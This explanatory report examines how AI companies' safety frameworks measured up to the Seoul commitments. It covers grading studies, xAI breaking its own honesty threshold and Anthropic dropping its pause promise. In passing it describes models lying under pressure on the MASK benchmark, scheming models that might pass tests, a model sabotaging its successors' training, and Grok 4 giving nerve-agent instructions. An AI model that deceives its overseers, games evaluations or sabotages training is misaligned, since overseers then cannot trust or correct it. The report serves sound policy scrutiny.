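Mistral still had a poor safety record in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave it a failing overall grade in its safety index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That grade covers much more than frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also lists five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and Mistral is not among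 them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) surveys the country's voluntary safety efforts and mentions no framework from any of the three Chinese signatories. It does describe a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 for developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on development or release. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to test models before release, so a company without a Seoul framework may still have made safety promises in China. Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung may have published something since METR's count.

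### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had fulfilled every component of the pledge. In the press release for its Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) reported on 19 February that ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the tracker's results showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

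These figures fit METR's list, which omits six of the original sixteen companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These are probably the six that failed. Meta and xAI had published something, so they are probably among the four that partly complied.

The best grade was a B- even though six companies had fully met the commitments, because the grades reflected quality as well as compliance. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. The tracker's author advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take".

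METR's comparison gives no grades, but it can be used for a narrower check against the pledge. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, although paragraph IV of the pledge covers both. Cohere's framework has none of the three. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, much as its chief executive's statement in Seoul had suggested.

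METR finds accountability in all twelve frameworks and Stein-Perlman found it in almost none, but they use different standards. METR counts a stated intention to set up internal or external oversight, while Stein-Perlman wanted outsiders to be able to tell whether the company had done its work properly.

### Are weak frameworks better than none?

Some observers hoped that even poor frameworks would improve with time. Companies might compete to look safest to attract staff and public trust. Or they might try different practices, and governments could then write the best ones into law. Stein-Perlman saw little evidence for either in February 2025. Companies showed no great urgency, and their frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were.

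The hope for legislation has since proved better founded. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies define measurable levels of risk under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An auditor can also check a company against its written framework, as Anthropic's promised yearly review was meant to do. But if a company has promised only "appropriate safeguards", an auditor or a court will struggle to show that it broke that promise.

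A commenter in a later discussion of xAI thought many frameworks were actively harmful, because companies had written them to confuse people about the risks, and that fewer would often be better. Stein-Perlman shared the pessimism but still found the frameworks useful as evidence about the companies. For example, a company that plans only to lower its model's score on a biological weapons test is thinking less seriously about misuse than one that plans to check whether its safeguards can withstand an attack.

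## Have the frameworks held up since the deadline?

The frameworks have mostly become weaker on the most important Seoul commitment, the promise to halt. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Meanwhile, their models had become capable enough for those promises to matter. In the summer of 2025, Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that companies had until recently said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They were relying on filters to block harmful answers and on security to prevent theft of the model weights.

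### Protecting the weights

In *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* (2025), Stein-Perlman had already examined the companies' security plans using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, but the companies' frameworks included plans only for level 3 or 4, even for powerful AI. He thought this would matter most once AI could greatly speed up AI research. If a rival can steal such a model straight away, the developer can't put much effort into safety without falling behind.

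A company also can't adopt level 5 as soon as it needs it. Stein-Perlman gathered from conversations with security specialists that preparation would probably take at least a couple of years. Level 5 would also slow a company's work, so any company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. He wanted each company to say what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit when it fell short of that.

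Stein-Perlman found OpenAI's standard too vague for anyone to tell whether the company met it. Google DeepMind repeatedly described its security levels as recommendations. Anthropic's level 3 standard was more specific, but it excluded insiders who could request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic had added this exception at the last minute, and Stein-Perlman presumed it did so because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. The exception is large because an outside attacker can often get in by hacking an insider.

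### xAI's final framework

xAI published its final framework on 20 August 2025. Stein-Perlman's main objection in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* was to its test for loss of control. xAI would release a model if its "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark asks a model the same question twice, once under pressure to give a false answer and once neutrally. In one item the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral one.

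A test like this measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. As with the draft's benchmarks, a scheming model might also behave well on the test. The 50% limit is also very lax, because evasive answers don't count as dishonest. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

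The draft's example thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which Stein-Perlman had praised in February, were gone. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, scored well above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI also said its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, but gave no evidence. The following week its chief executive, Elon Musk, said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

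To limit misuse, xAI promised that models with dangerous capabilities would answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. About a week after xAI published its framework, Grok 4 still gave instructions for making the nerve agent sarin when asked directly, though it later stopped. Stein-Perlman gave xAI some credit for the framework's section on transparency and outside review, especially a plan to assess xAI's internal use of AI.

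When he republished the post a week later, xAI had not replied and he had heard no disagreement. But in a discussion of xAI, one reader argued that frameworks are mostly powerless and that a company's lobbying on regulation matters more.

xAI broke its new rule almost at once. A week after publishing the framework, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to an addendum to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for either. The Information reported the violation and quoted Stein-Perlman, who was concerned that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". A poor threshold had one advantage here. It was a number, so an outsider could catch the breach from xAI's own documents, which would have been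 much harder with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

xAI has since replaced the framework at least twice. The December 2025 version states that it complies with California's new law on AI transparency, and a further version took effect on 30 June 2026.

### The scorecard and its end

The 13 July 2025 version of Stein-Perlman's scorecard on AI Lab Watch gives broader context for the companies' frameworks. It scores the companies' safety practices, not their compliance with the Seoul commitments.

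| Category (weight) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming risks (21%) | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse (12%) | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
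| Preparing for extreme security (12%) | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information (8%) | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning (6%) | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Anthropic earned about a third of its total score by doing and supporting safety research, which companies don't have to mention in a Seoul framework. Scores are lowest for scheming, which the pledge doesn't cover, and for extreme security, for which the companies planned too little in their frameworks.

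In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman said he did not "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than any existing substitute. He saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so his tracking of the companies there ended five months before the largest change to a framework. The last newsletter post listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, about companies' policy advocacy, is also from that September.

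### Testing the "vague and weak" verdict

A much more systematic study largely supports what Stein-Perlman wrote in February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did the study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

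Vagueness accounts for many of the low marks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because they used words such as "severe" that outsiders can't measure. The scorers also marked down phrases like "we may consider". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, since companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The frameworks did better on how a company decides whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve companies scoring at least 50%.

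The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best practice came from outside the five leading developers. G42, for example, has a dedicated risk committee and promises annual external audits, though SaferAI helped write its framework. The 54% score is evidence that companies could promise more, but it doesn't prove that any one company could carry out every best practice. A company far from the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because it is less likely to have to act on them.

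The study checks whether a framework contains a process but not whether the process is any good, so a company can score well for a clear threshold that is far too high. This is an important limitation, as Stein-Perlman had called the level of the thresholds "absolutely crucial". The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but Google DeepMind was 16 points ahead of Meta on AI Lab Watch. Meta's framework had more explicit risk scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The scoring involves judgement too, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

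### The promise to halt

On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and will add stricter safeguards if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

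Anthropic kept its commitment to level 3 protections regardless of what its rivals do. But it now only recommends protection against theft by states, as a measure for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. RAND itself describes level 5 security as "currently not possible".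 Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic replaced the pause with promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports are to describe any gaps between Anthropic's own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Stein-Perlman had asked for something close to this on security in 2025, but not as a replacement for a pause.

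People disagree about how binding the old promise was. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover a rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic commenting on the post said that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and called the change "massive". Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken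 its commitments.

Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead would get much less attention.

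Whether the change breaches paragraph IV of the Seoul text depends on how much the pledge's revision clause allows. A framework that lets a company go ahead when it can't keep the risks below its thresholds doesn't meet paragraph IV. In Anthropic's defence, approaches "may evolve" under the pledge if companies publish their reasons, and Anthropic explained itself at length. But the clause is more naturally read as covering how a company keeps the promise, because if it allowed a company to remove the halt altogether, paragraph IV would never have bound anyone. On that reading, Anthropic followed the procedure for making changes, but its framework no longer contains something the company promised in Seoul. Whether Anthropic's conduct breached the pledge is a separate question, and Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

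Other companies explained their changes less. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the frameworks from Google DeepMind and xAI and found weaker commitments without clear justification. Google DeepMind removed a figure it had given as an example of dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It also began to allow release decisions to be based on how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and replaced its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it might do so. Unexplained changes like these are harder to defend under the revision clause than Anthropic's.

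OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Meta's threshold depended on competitors from the start, because it applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

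The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. No company scored above C- on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. The reviewers found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override its safety advisers.

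One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell's claim goes further than the frameworks, which leave room for such a release but don't announce one. As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore deserve some caution, but the companies' own documents support the finding about pauses.

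### Outside scrutiny and legal duties

In 2024, Stein-Perlman found little serious outside assessment of the companies' models, and nothing in the pledge about scheming or specifically about internal deployment. There has been some progress on all three since then. Anthropic's new policy covers the risk that a model with extensive access could sabotage the training or use of its successors. Its Risk Reports also cover models it uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

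On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

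Stein-Perlman had wanted something similar in February 2025. But Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic itself decides whether its redactions are significant. None of its models required a review when it announced the policy, although it was already running pilots.

The law now requires some of what companies had only promised. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large frontier developers publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the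 EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. The code also requires safety reports, which Williams and Freund consider broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

These rules might have changed the outcome for Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had published a numerical limit and exceeded it, and California can now fine a company for violating its own framework. But punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer, vaguer ones. The EU's approach guards against this better because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Anthropic has already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the RSP in force at the time, so some of the company's more ambitious promises may remain voluntary.
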